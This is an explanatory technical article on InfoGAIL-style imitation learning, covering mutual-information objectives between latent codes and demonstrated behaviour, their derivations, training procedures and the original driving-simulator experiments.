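# Maximising mutual information between demonstrations and latent intention codes in imitation learning

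## The problem of mixed demonstrations and the ideas needed to follow the method

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of people or scripted experts doing it. Many imitation learning methods assume that one expert produced all the recordings, or that several experts behaved alike. Maximising the mutual information between behaviour and a latent code is a technique for data that break this assumption. The training procedure draws a latent code at random, gives it to the program as an extra input, and rewards the program for behaviour that lets a second network predict the code. If training goes well, each value of the code comes to represent one of the ways of behaving in the recordings.

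Overtaking is the usual example. A driver can pass a slower car on the left or on the right, and recordings of several drivers, or of one driver on several days, will contain both. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017), one of the two papers that brought the technique to imitation learning, used recordings of people passing on both sides in a racing simulator. The recordings are not labelled by side. A learner that treats them all as one driver's work has to find a single way of driving that accounts for both. Depending on the method, it steers between the two and into the slower car, passes on only one side, or produces a manoeuvre that no driver performed.

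### Learning from demonstrations

At each time step the environment is in some state, s. For the simulated car, the state consists of the camera image, the speed, the last two actions and the damage so far. The learner responds with an action, a, which for the car sets the steering, acceleration and brakes. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, τ, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of an expert, and a rollout is a trajectory that the learned policy produces. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function scores every step, and the learner finds a policy with a high total reward by trial and error. Imitation learning uses demonstrations instead of a reward.

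Behavioural cloning is the simplest approach. It treats the demonstrations as pairs of question and answer, state and action, and fits a network to predict the action from the state. The common measure of error is the squared difference between prediction and demonstrated action, and the prediction that minimises it is the mean. Suppose that at the moment of decision half the drivers steer left (−1) and half steer right (+1). A prediction u then has the average error

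$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(u-1)^2 = u^2 + 1.$$

Driving straight on, u = 0, has an error of 1, while either real manoeuvre has an error of 2. If 70% of the drivers go left, the best prediction moves to −0.4, a weak swerve to the left.

The same failure occurs outside driving and with newer methods. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it for a walking robot, where the mean of a left and a right detour points into the obstacle. Their policy computes the available passages from the positions of nearby obstacles and learns only which to take and how. It succeeded in 96.5% of tests in familiar settings and 95.2% in new ones, against at most 43% and 20% for four other methods of learning from recorded data. Averaging cannot account for the whole difference, because their policy is also given the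 location of the gaps. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) notes that in driving, a network trained on squared error may collapse onto one dominant mode instead of averaging, where a mode is a distinct cluster of behaviour in the data.

Behavioural cloning has a second weakness, even with a single demonstrator, because its errors compound. A small error takes the policy into a state slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where its next error is likely to be larger.

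Inverse reinforcement learning asks "why" the expert behaves in a certain way, while cloning asks only "how", as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) put it in their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*. The program looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations score better than other behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward. Many of these algorithms need a lot of computation because they must run reinforcement learning again for each candidate reward. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) also point out, in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, that infinitely many reward functions fit any set of demonstrations, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. Mixed demonstrations add to this ambiguity. A single reward for getting ahead without a collision explains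 the left and right passes equally well but doesn't separate them, and a pair of rewards, one for each side, also explains them.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found a way to train the policy without first recovering a reward function. Their method, GAIL, is a contest between two networks, the policy and a discriminator, D. The discriminator takes one state and one action and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the pair came from the policy and not from a demonstration. Training repeats three steps:

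1. Run the current policy to collect rollouts.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that its output rises on pairs from the rollouts and falls on pairs from the demonstrations.
3. Adjust the policy by reinforcement learning, with −log D(s, a) as the reward, so that it produces more of the pairs that the discriminator takes for demonstrated ones.

Apart from an optional bonus for randomness in the policy, the objective is

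$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{rollouts}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

Some authors, including Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, define D as the probability that the pair is the expert's, so they write the same reward as −log(1 − D). Training reaches equilibrium when the discriminator's best estimate is ½ for every pair, and the policy then visits each combination of state and action as often as the demonstrators do. On a simulated humanoid, the hardest of their nine control tasks, Ho and Ermon's policies matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

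Matching the frequency of single state-action pairs is a weaker requirement than matching whole trajectories. When Li and colleagues trained GAIL on their mixed overtaking demonstrations, the car passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left, where the other demonstrations had placed it. The discriminator evaluates only single pairs, and most pairs in that rollout resemble some pair in the data.

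At any instant, the policy in this experiment outputs a bell curve of actions with a fixed width, which cannot favour both hard left and hard right. The GAIL version also took a latent code as input, so it could have gone left on one value of the code and right on the other. But the GAIL objective does not reward a policy for using the code, and the two kinds of pass did not separate.

### Entropy and mutual information

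Supplying that incentive requires a measure of how strongly behaviour depends on the code. Information theory, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, founded, has one. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. Many machine-learning papers use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

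Mutual information is the amount by which observing one variable reduces the entropy of another. For a code c and a behaviour b,

$$I(c;b) = H(c) - H(c\,|\,b),$$

where H(c|b) is the uncertainty about the code that remains, on average, for someone who has seen the behaviour. Take a policy with two equally likely code values and 100 rollouts:

| | Passes on the left | Passes on the right | Total |
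|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Code 2 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Before watching a rollout, an observer considers the two codes equally likely, so H(c) is 1 bit. Seeing a pass on the left raises the probability of code 1 to 0.9, and seeing a pass on the right does the same for code 2. Either way, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits (0.37 nats).

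A policy that ignored its code would put 25 rollouts in each cell and score 0. One that always went left on code 1 and right on code 2 would score 1 bit, the most that a code with two equally likely values can carry. A policy that always passed on the left would also score 0 because its behaviour, though consistent, would be the same under both codes. Mutual information is symmetric, so H(b) − H(b|c) gives the same 0.53 bits. This form shows that a high score requires behaviour to vary between codes and stay consistent within each one.

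Swapping the two rows of the table does not change the score, so which code value comes to mean "left" during training is arbitrary. The column headings do not affect the score either. If they were "brakes early" and "brakes late", with the same counts below, the score would still be 0.53 bits.

The table counts rollouts because demonstrations have no codes attached. The demonstrations influence the policy through the discriminator. A policy could earn the mutual information reward alone by hitting the left barrier on code 1 and the right barrier on code 2, but the discriminator would penalise both because no demonstrator drove that way. To earn both rewards, the policy's behaviour must resemble the demonstrations and differ from code to code, and the obvious way to achieve this is to divide the demonstrated behaviour among the codes. Such a table can't be filled in for whole trajectories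 of camera images, so in practice a network that predicts the code, the code predictor Q, provides a lower bound on the mutual information.

### Goal, strategy and style

A code that separates two kinds of behaviour might stand for any of several things. One is the demonstrator's goal, which is what a reward function would describe and what "intention" properly refers to. Another is a strategy, one of several ways of reaching the same goal. Chen, Paleja and colleagues illustrate the difference with tennis, where all players want to win, but some rush the net behind their serve and others wait to counter-punch. They also observe that different strategies may come from different people or from one person who has mastered several, so sorting the data by demonstrator would not necessarily sort it by strategy.

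A code might also represent a personal style that someone carries from one task to the next, such as leaving wide gaps or steering gently. *PECAN* (2024) separates style from task by learning a space for each, and tests this on driving styles shared between a highway and an intersection.

The data do not record which of these is at work. Suppose a recording shows a car passing on the right. The driver may have wanted an exit on that side, which is a different goal. The driver may also have just wanted to get ahead and found the right lane clear, or may pass on the right everywhere from habit. The steering can be identical in all three cases. The categories also overlap. Chen, Paleja and colleagues model each demonstrator's reward as a shared task reward plus a weighted reward for the preferred strategy, so in their model even a preference for the left lane is part of the driver's goal.

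Researchers have described the same kind of code in all of these terms. Li and colleagues write about skills, habits and preferences for different strategies. The other founding paper, *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues, 2017), calls its code a "latent intention" and assumes that each expert optimises a different reward function. Yet it describes the work of Li and colleagues as detecting "driving styles". *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) calls what InfoGAIL's code represents "hidden styles", and *UpSkill* (2026) calls it "latent intention". The algorithm is much the same under every name, so the name is not evidence of what a code has captured.

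### Origin and present place

The idea comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network, on which GAIL is modelled, trains a generator that turns random numbers into pictures against a discriminator that separates those pictures from real ones. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) split the generator's random input into plain noise and a short code. The generator could ignore the code, so the paper added a reward for mutual information between code and picture. On handwritten digits, with ten equally likely code values, the mutual information reached 3.32 bits (2.30 nats), the maximum for ten values. A comparison network without the reward made little use of its code. When the researchers matched each code value to a digit after training, the codes classified digits with an error of 5%, although training had used no labels. Digits are an easy test, however, because they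 fall into ten well-separated classes and the researchers knew to use ten code values.

Two groups independently applied the idea to imitation in 2017. Li and colleagues added the InfoGAN reward to GAIL and tested it on driving, where a two-valued code came to separate left passes from right ones. Hausman and colleagues began from inverse reinforcement learning. They sought a policy whose actions vary widely when the code is unknown but little once it is fixed, and showed that the same objective can be derived from InfoGAN. Their simulated robots reached for different targets, or ran forwards, ran backwards and jumped. These are strictly different goals, whereas passing on the left and passing on the right are more naturally two strategies for one goal. The two founding papers therefore applied nearly the same method to different kinds of hidden cause.

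In their survey, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis classify InfoGAIL as an explicit imitation method, meaning that the learner sees the expert's actions as well as the states. Within that category, they place it among the adversarial methods derived from GAIL. They present it as an answer to GAIL's inability to handle several modes, but they still list demonstrations that mix valid strategies among the field's pressing open problems.

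Much recent robotics work uses other methods to keep alternatives apart. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes policies that do this by diffusion, which turns random noise into an action sequence step by step, or by learning an energy function that favours demonstrated actions. These methods do not always preserve the modes either. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026), a robot learned to rotate a T-shaped object from demonstrations that pushed it clockwise and anticlockwise, with both directions equally represented in every training batch. All ten training runs produced policies that pushed almost exclusively one way, and the favoured direction differed between runs. A latent variable does not guarantee variety either. *Physical AI* notes that ACT, a widely used method that learns such a variable for action sequences, fixes it at its average value when the robot runs, so its success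 does not show that it can produce distinct strategies on demand.

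## Writing the objective: from mutual information to something trainable

Calculating the mutual information between codes and trajectories requires the posterior, P(c|τ), the probability that the policy was using code c, given the trajectory τ it produced. We can find this by counting for the table of left and right passes, but not for trajectories of camera images. In principle, Bayes' rule gives the posterior from the policy's action probabilities, but this means running the policy over the whole trajectory once for every code value, and a continuous code has infinitely many. The usual solution is to train the code predictor, Q, to estimate the posterior, and maximise a quantity that never exceeds the true mutual information.

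### A lower bound on the information

Q takes a trajectory as input and outputs a probability, Q(c|τ), for each code value. The bound follows from the definition of mutual information in four lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
I(c;\tau) &= H(c) - H(c\,|\,\tau)\\
&= H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_c P(c|\tau)\log P(c|\tau)\Big]\\
&= H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_c P(c|\tau)\log \frac{P(c|\tau)}{Q(c|\tau)}\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}[\log Q(c|\tau)]\\
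&\ge H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}[\log Q(c|\tau)].
\end{aligned}
$$

Line two expands the conditional entropy, and line three adds and subtracts log Q. The sum containing the ratio P/Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far Q's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and zero only when the two distributions are identical, so dropping it gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The gap between the mutual information and the bound equals the average KL divergence between the posterior and Q.

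Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, proposed the bound for a communication problem, where a sender must encode a message so that a receiver can recover it from a noisy signal. In imitation learning, the policy is the encoder, the trajectory is the signal and Q is the decoder. Barber and Agakov alternated between improving the encoder and improving the decoder, keeping the other fixed each time. They also showed that maximising the bound maximises a lower limit on the average log-probability of a correct reconstruction.

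Estimating the bound does not require the posterior. The program draws a code, runs the policy with it, and records the logarithm of the probability that Q assigns to that code. It then averages these values over many rollouts and adds H(c). This works because drawing a code and then an output gives the same distribution of pairs as drawing an output and then a code from the posterior, a lemma Chen and colleagues proved in the InfoGAN paper.

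Suppose two codes are equally likely, so H(c) is 1 bit, and Q gives the right code a probability of 0.9 on every rollout. Since log₂ 0.9 = −0.152, the bound is 1 − 0.152 = 0.848 bits (0.588 nats). The true mutual information is 1 bit, because the code with the higher probability under Q is always the right one. The missing 0.152 bits are the KL divergence between the true posterior, which gives the right code a probability of 1, and Q, which gives it 0.9.

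In the earlier table of passes, a well-trained Q would also give 0.9 to the likelier code, but that code would be wrong in a tenth of the rollouts. The average logarithm would be 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = −0.47, so the bound would be 0.53 bits. This equals the true mutual information because Q matches the posterior, and the shortfall from 1 bit comes from the policy's inconsistency. The bound can also be negative. If the policy ignored its code and Q still gave 0.9 to one of the two values, that value would be correct half the time and the bound would be −0.74 bits, although the true mutual information would be 0.

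A high value of the bound is more informative than a low one. Mutual information cannot exceed H(c), so a bound close to H(c) must be almost equal to the mutual information. A low bound may mean that the policy makes little use of the code or that Q is a poor predictor. When Chen and colleagues measured a low bound for their comparison network, they had to assume that Q was flexible enough to approximate the posterior before concluding that the pictures contained little information about the code.

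The same ambiguity affects the policy during training. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, studied it in skill discovery, a related field where a program learns varied behaviour from the information reward without demonstrations. When the policy reaches unfamiliar states, Q has no training data for them and predicts badly, so the reward falls even if the new behaviour would be easy to recognise after more training. To counter this, they train several code predictors and add a bonus where the predictors disagree. They also convert the bound into an effective number of codes by raising 2 to the power of its value in bits, so 0.848 bits corresponds to 1.8 codes and 0.53 bits to 1.4.

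### The InfoGAIL objective

Li and colleagues add the bound to the GAIL objective. Writing L for the bound and λ for the information weight, the result is

$$\min_{\pi,Q}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{rollouts}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda L(\pi,Q) - \lambda_H H(\pi),$$

$$L(\pi,Q) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c),\;\tau\sim\pi(\cdot|\cdot,c)}[\log Q(c|\tau)].$$

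The first two terms come from GAIL. Only the first depends on the policy, now π(a|s,c), and it rewards steps that the discriminator classifies as demonstrated. The information term, λL, rewards behaviour that leads Q to assign a high probability to the code in use. The entropy term, λ_H H(π), rewards randomness in the policy's actions. It has no effect in the driving experiments, because the policy's actions follow a Gaussian with fixed variance, which has constant entropy. Li and colleagues omit this term from the objective on their poster.

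The two main rewards can conflict. Suppose a manoeuvre raises Q's probability for the right code from 0.5 to 0.9, but also makes the step look less like a demonstration, so that D rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The information reward grows by 0.848λ bits, while the imitation reward, −log₂ D, falls from 1 to 0.322, a loss of 0.678. The manoeuvre therefore increases the combined reward for any λ above 0.8. If λ is large enough, the best policy under this objective may include behaviour that no demonstrator showed.

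H(c) is constant as long as the code prior is fixed, and implementations often omit it. Omitting it changes nothing when all episodes have the same length. But if a crash ends the episode, the omission penalises longer episodes, because log Q is never above zero and every further step adds another penalty. Strouse and colleagues subtract log p(c) from the reward, so that a uniform guess earns zero and a better one earns a positive reward. Li and colleagues instead give the car a constant reward at every time step to keep it on the road, which counters the same effect.

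Since demonstrations have no codes, only rollouts contribute to the information term. The discriminator, through which the demonstrations enter the objective, does not receive the code. It compares the rollouts of all codes, pooled together, with all the demonstrations. If ρ_c(s,a) is the frequency with which the policy visits a pair under code c, and ρ_E(s,a) is the demonstrators' frequency, a perfect match requires only that

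$$\sum_c p(c)\,\rho_c(s,a) = \rho_E(s,a).$$

Many ways of dividing the demonstrated behaviour among the codes satisfy this equation. The information term favours divisions with little overlap between codes, regardless of why the demonstrators differ.

A similar information term works alongside rewards other than a discriminator's. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots fence, box and play air hockey against earlier versions of themselves. One policy chooses among five or six codes, and another turns the chosen code into movement. Training adds log Q to the reward for success in the game. The game determines which behaviour is useful, and the information term ties different behaviours to different codes. Rho and colleagues chose this combination because complex bodies can move in many distinguishable ways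 that have no practical meaning. In InfoGAIL, the discriminator is meant to exclude such movements.

### A second derivation, from entropy

Hausman and colleagues reach the same kind of objective from inverse reinforcement learning. They start from a standard rule that chooses the highest-entropy policy among those that fit the demonstrations. For several demonstrators with different intentions, i, they instead maximise H(a|s) − H(a|s,i), which is high when actions in a given state vary widely but vary little once the intention is known.

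To turn this into a reward, they rewrite the policy as

$$\pi(a|s,i) = p(i|s,a)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{p(i)}.$$

Taking logarithms and averaging gives H(a|s,i) = H(a|s) − H(i) − E[log p(i|s,a)], and therefore

$$H(a|s) - H(a|s,i) = H(i) + \mathbb{E}[\log p(i|s,a)].$$

Replacing p(i|s,a) with a network gives the same information term as the earlier bound, but with a single state and action instead of a trajectory. Hausman and colleagues also weight the two entropies separately. If the weights are equal, only the information term remains. If the weight on H(a|s) is larger, the policy is also rewarded for randomness.

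The rewriting relies on an unstated assumption. Bayes' rule has p(i|s), the probability of the intention given the state, in the denominator, where Hausman and colleagues have p(i). The two are equal only if the state gives no information about the intention. This is true in the starting state, and it stays true throughout an episode if the program draws a new intention at every step, as in their formula for the probability of a trajectory. But a driver who means to pass on the left keeps that intention for many steps, and Li and colleagues keep the code fixed for the whole rollout. With a fixed code, the assumption fails as soon as the codes lead to different states. For example, a car already in the left lane is probably following the "left" code, whatever its next action.

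The chain rule of information shows what the assumption changes:

$$I(i;s,a) = I(i;s) + I(i;a\,|\,s).$$

The entropy difference with which Hausman and colleagues begin is, by definition, I(i;a|s), the information that the action adds for someone who already knows the state. The expression with which they end, H(i) + E[log p(i|s,a)], is I(i;s,a), the information in state and action together. The two differ by I(i;s), the information in the state alone. Overtaking with two equally likely intentions gives these values in bits:

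| Stage of the manoeuvre | I(i;s) | I(i;a\|s) | I(i;s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach: same positions, same steering | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fork: same positions, opposite steering | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alongside: different lanes, same steering | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Taken literally, the entropy difference would reward the policy only at the fork, and not for being in different lanes afterwards. The objective that Hausman and colleagues train rewards both, so it better suits demonstrators with different destinations. This objective does not depend on the faulty step, because their alternative derivation, from InfoGAN, bounds I(i;s,a) directly.

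Later work on skill discovery departs more sharply from the entropy argument. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) maximise I(s;c) + H(a|s) − I(a;c|s), which simplifies to H(c) − H(c|s) + H(a|s,c). The subtracted term, I(a;c|s), is the quantity Hausman and colleagues began with. Under this objective, actions should be as random as possible once the code is known, whereas Hausman and colleagues wanted them to be predictable. Eysenbach and colleagues reason that codes which remain recognisable despite random actions must occupy well-separated regions. They also want to exclude differences that have no visible effect, such as how hard a robot grips a cup that does not move.

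*Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) withholds actions from Q for a related reason. Otherwise, a policy could signal its code through its actions without affecting its surroundings. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues, 2026) measures information from states alone, so differences in action count only if they affect the resulting motion. It gives the example of a robot arm with more joints than it needs, where different joint movements can put the hand in nearly the same place.

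These objections are weaker in imitation learning, because the discriminator penalises twitches that no demonstrator made. They still apply, because demonstrators' steering always varies a little, and a policy can hide its code in variation of that size without leaving the range of the data. On the other hand, a Q that receives only states can miss a real difference between demonstrators when their actions already differ but their positions are still the same.

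### From whole trajectories to single steps

InfoGAIL defines its objective with Q(c|τ), which takes a whole trajectory, but to save computation it trains Q(c|s,a), which takes one state and one action. Each image in its driving task has 110 × 200 pixels in three colours, or 66,000 numbers, so a trajectory of 100 frames contains 6.6 million. Predicting from single steps also allows a reward at every step instead of only at the end of the episode. Achiam and colleagues compared both kinds of predictor and found that the per-step version learned faster, which they attribute to the more frequent reward.

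The substitute is still a valid lower bound. A step drawn at random from a trajectory cannot reveal more about the code than the whole trajectory does, so

$$H(c) + \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c|s,a)] \;\le\; I(c;s,a) \;\le\; I(c;\tau).$$

Training Q better narrows the gap on the left but not the one on the right, which depends on how the policy spreads the evidence over the episode.

Consider two equally likely codes that behave alike for six steps out of ten and completely differently for the other four. The whole trajectory always gives the code away, so it carries 1 bit. A randomly drawn step comes from the shared part with probability 0.6, where the best Q can do is assign ½ to each code, and from the distinct part with probability 0.4, where Q can be certain. The per-step information is

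$$1 + 0.6\log_2 \tfrac12 + 0.4\log_2 1 = 0.4 \text{ bits}$$

With Q(c|τ), the policy would gain nothing more by making the codes differ further. With Q(c|s,a), the average over steps is 0.4 bits (0.28 nats), so the policy can still gain up to 0.6 bits by making the six shared steps differ too. Discounting strengthens this incentive if the shared steps come first. At a discount of 0.9 per step, they make up 72% of the total weight, and the weighted average falls to 0.28 bits.

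The discriminator may not prevent this. Suppose every demonstrator approaches the slower car in the same way, drifting slightly to either side of the lane's centre for reasons unrelated to the coming manoeuvre. A policy can keep to the left half of that range on code 1 and the right half on code 2. Its positions pooled over both codes match the demonstrations exactly, so a discriminator that receives single pairs without codes cannot tell the two apart. Lane position during the approach now identifies the code, and the per-step information rises from 0.4 bits to 1 bit. The policy has also linked lane position to passing side, a link absent from the demonstrations.

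The information term can create differences that are absent from the demonstrations. Hausman and colleagues trained a simulated arm with two code values on demonstrations that all reached a single target in the same way. The arm learned a different route to the target for each value. To make this easier, the researchers had thinned out the demonstrated state-action pairs, which left the discriminator with less evidence about the original route. The result is useful if the aim is variety, but it would be wrong as an account of the demonstrators, who had only one way of doing the task.

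The per-step reward still allows codes to share some states. Eysenbach and colleagues placed a simulated agent at the end of a hallway that opened into a large room. The agent learned skills that shared the hallway, where they received little reward, and separated in the room, because reinforcement learning maximises the sum of rewards over the episode rather than each reward separately. The incentive to separate is strong where the environment permits it. For simple grid worlds, they also proved that the optimum of their objective divides the states evenly among the codes, with none shared. Their agents had no demonstrations to match. In imitation learning, the discriminator discourages this division wherever demonstrators shared states.

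Scoring single steps also undervalues habits that become apparent only through repetition. Suppose one driver brakes late at 60% of bends and another at 40%, independently each time. One bend provides 0.03 bits about who is driving, ten bends provide 0.25 bits, and a longer drive provides more. A per-step Q never combines this evidence, so its reward for reproducing the difference is close to zero, and the policy gains more from some other difference that is visible in a single step.

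Information about order can be lost in the same way. Achiam and colleagues note that a sum of per-step scores may fail to separate behaviours that pass through the same states in a different sequence. For example, clockwise and anticlockwise laps of a circle cover the same positions. Adding the action helps because it shows the direction of travel, and including some history in the state also helps. In a test with three kinds of circular path, Li and colleagues defined the state as the last five positions.

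Other methods give Q more of the trajectory. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) combines a discriminator with a code predictor, as InfoGAIL does, but gives both of them two successive states instead of a state and an action. Achiam and colleagues give Q only the changes between eleven evenly spaced observations from each episode. Their version learned some behaviour of a different kind, defined by a pattern of motion rather than a destination, but the three methods they compared scored about equally on their other measures. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the bound for whole trajectories and implements Q as a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier steps.

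If the code can change during an episode, a predictor that reads the whole trajectory has the further drawback of using later events to infer an earlier code. *Directed-Info GAIL* (2018) replaces mutual information with directed information, which counts only what the trajectory so far, together with the earlier codes, reveals about the current code. Its Q can therefore run during the episode.

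## Training the policy, the discriminator and the code predictor

InfoGAIL trains three networks in alternation: the policy, the discriminator and the code predictor, Q. Li and colleagues describe a short version of the algorithm, which follows the objective directly, and a longer one with the changes they made in order to train on camera images. One iteration of the longer version goes as follows:

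1. Draw a batch of codes from the code prior.
2. Run the policy once for each code, keeping the code fixed for the whole rollout. Add the rollouts to a replay buffer, which also holds rollouts from earlier iterations.
3. Draw equal numbers of state-action pairs from the buffer and from the demonstrations.
4. Adjust the discriminator so that its output rises on pairs from rollouts and falls on demonstrated pairs. Then clip each of its weights to the range from −0.01 to 0.01.
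5. Adjust Q so that it assigns a higher probability to the code behind each rollout pair.
6. Adjust the policy by trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy can change in one update.

The policy's reward for a step is

$$r(s,a,c) = -D(s,a) + \lambda \log Q(c|s,a) + \lambda_0\, r_{\text{extra}}(s),$$

where r_extra is an optional reward that the researchers write by hand. The discriminator and Q update first, so they have already trained on the policy's latest behaviour when they score it. Training Q is ordinary supervised learning, because the program knows which code it drew. The policy needs reinforcement learning because gradients cannot pass through the simulator.

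At first the policy behaves almost identically under every code. The codes separate because the information term amplifies small accidental differences. Suppose the car passes on the left in 60% of rollouts under code 1 and 40% under code 2. After a left pass, a well-trained Q gives code 1 a probability of 0.6. Under code 1, the information term, before weighting by λ, is then log₂(0.6/0.4) = 0.58 bits higher for a left pass than for a right pass. This makes left passes more common under code 1, which raises the probability Q gives code 1 after a left pass. When the split reaches 90 to 10, the difference is 3.17 bits.

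### Reasons for the engineering choices

GAIL's original discriminator outputs the probability D that a sample came from the policy, and the reward −log D is almost flat when the discriminator identifies rollouts with high confidence. If D is 0.999 on one rollout and 0.99 on a better one, the rewards are 0.001 and 0.014 bits, so the improvement earns the policy little extra reward. Li and colleagues replaced this loss with the one from the Wasserstein GAN, a variant of the generative adversarial network. Their discriminator outputs an unrestricted score, and training maximises the amount by which the average score of rollouts exceeds that of demonstrations.

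Clipping the weights keeps the score from changing too steeply. If the score can change only gradually between similar inputs, the largest possible gap is proportional to the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one distribution must move to become the other. Suppose every demonstration keeps to the centre of the lane and every rollout runs 3 metres to one side. Moving the rollouts to within 1 metre of the centre cuts the Wasserstein distance from 3 to 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original loss measures, stays at its maximum of 1 bit because the two sets still do not overlap. Li and colleagues also expected the Wasserstein loss to reduce mode collapse, the tendency of adversarial training to reproduce only some of the behaviour in the data.

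In InfoGAN, the discriminator and the code predictor share all their layers except the last. Here the code predictor Q has its own network, because the Wasserstein discriminator needs clipped weights and an optimiser without momentum, and both restrictions would make a shared network worse at predicting codes.

The replay buffer reduces the variance of the updates. A batch of new rollouts is a small sample, so the gradient depends heavily on which manoeuvres the batch happens to contain. Adding older rollouts enlarges the sample, although they come from earlier versions of the policy.

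To save time, training starts from a policy already fitted to the demonstrations by behavioural cloning. Li, Song and Ermon's released training script loads these weights before the first iteration. The policy's images also pass through a network pretrained to classify photographs, because 80 demonstrations are few for learning both visual features and how to drive.

The hand-written reward supplies knowledge that the demonstrations convey poorly. In the turning and passing tasks, it is the constant reward per time step, which favours staying on the road. The size of such a reward has to be chosen carefully. When Li and colleagues set the reward for avoiding collisions too high, the car responded to a vehicle in front by turning the wheel repeatedly, because the extra friction slowed it down sharply.

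### The 2017 experiments

In the first experiment, a point moved across a plane at constant speed, and the policy chose its direction at each step. The unlabelled demonstrations traced three kinds of roughly circular path. Li and colleagues compared behavioural cloning, GAIL and InfoGAIL, all with the same network and a three-valued code as input. The cloned policy drifted away from the circles as its errors compounded. GAIL produced circular paths but did not separate the three kinds. InfoGAIL produced a different kind for each code value. Since GAIL also had the code, comparing it with InfoGAIL isolates the effect of the information term, although the results are plotted paths without a numerical score.

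The driving experiments used TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. In the "turn" task, the driver took a bend in the inside or outside lane. In the "pass" task, the driver overtook on the left or right. Each task had 80 hand-recorded demonstrations of 100 frames each, and a code with two equally likely values.

Early in training, the car often collided or left its lane, and the two codes produced similar paths. The paths then moved apart, and the car travelled farther on average before colliding. By the end, each code produced its own manoeuvre with few exceptions. On the turning task, Li and colleagues also tried a code halfway between the two values, which the policy had never received in training. The car took a path between the inside and outside lanes. An intermediate path is sensible on a bend, but in overtaking, a path midway between a left and a right pass would run into the slower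 car.

To test Q, they gave it state-action pairs from the demonstrations and compared its preferred code with the driver's actual manoeuvre. On turning, Q classified almost every pair correctly. The results for passing were as follows, with the last column converting each accuracy into bits on the assumption that both sides are equally common and errors fall equally on each:

| Method | Trained on labels? | Accuracy | Information per pair |
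|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | No | 50% | 0 bits |
| k-means, which groups similar pairs | No | 55.4% | 0.01 bits |
| PCA, which finds the main directions of variation | No | 61.7% | 0.04 bits |
| InfoGAIL's Q | No | 81.9% | 0.32 bits |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | Yes | 85.8% | 0.41 bits |
| Convolutional network (CNN) | Yes | 90.8% | 0.56 bits |

Q had trained only on rollouts, so its accuracy on demonstrations is evidence that the policy's two manoeuvres resemble the drivers' own. Q also had an advantage over k-means and PCA, which treat each pair separately. All the frames of a rollout share one code, so Q could learn that a frame from the approach and a frame from the overtaking belong together. Some errors are probably unavoidable, because a single frame from early in the approach may not show which way the driver will go. Even the network trained on labels misclassified about one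 pair in eleven.

In plain GAIL, the discriminator did not stop the policy from passing a slower car on the right and then swerving left. The information term penalises such a rollout. Suppose Q gives the "right" code a probability of 0.9 on frames to the right of the slower car and 0.1 on frames to the left. Under that code, a rollout that stays on the right averages log₂ 0.9 = −0.15 bits per step, while one that spends half its steps on each side averages −1.74 bits. Switching sides therefore lowers the policy's reward by an average of 1.59λ bits per step, even though the discriminator still evaluates each state-action pair separately.

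For a separate experiment, Li and colleagues also report how far the car drove before a collision. A human driver recorded 20 demonstrations of 500 frames while driving as fast as possible among other cars. The hand-written reward encouraged speed.

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 701.83 |
| GAIL | 914.45 |
| Full method without the replay buffer | 1031.13 |
| Full method without the added reward | 1123.89 |
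| Full method without the Wasserstein loss | 1177.72 |
| Full method | 1226.68 |
| Human driver | 1203.51 |

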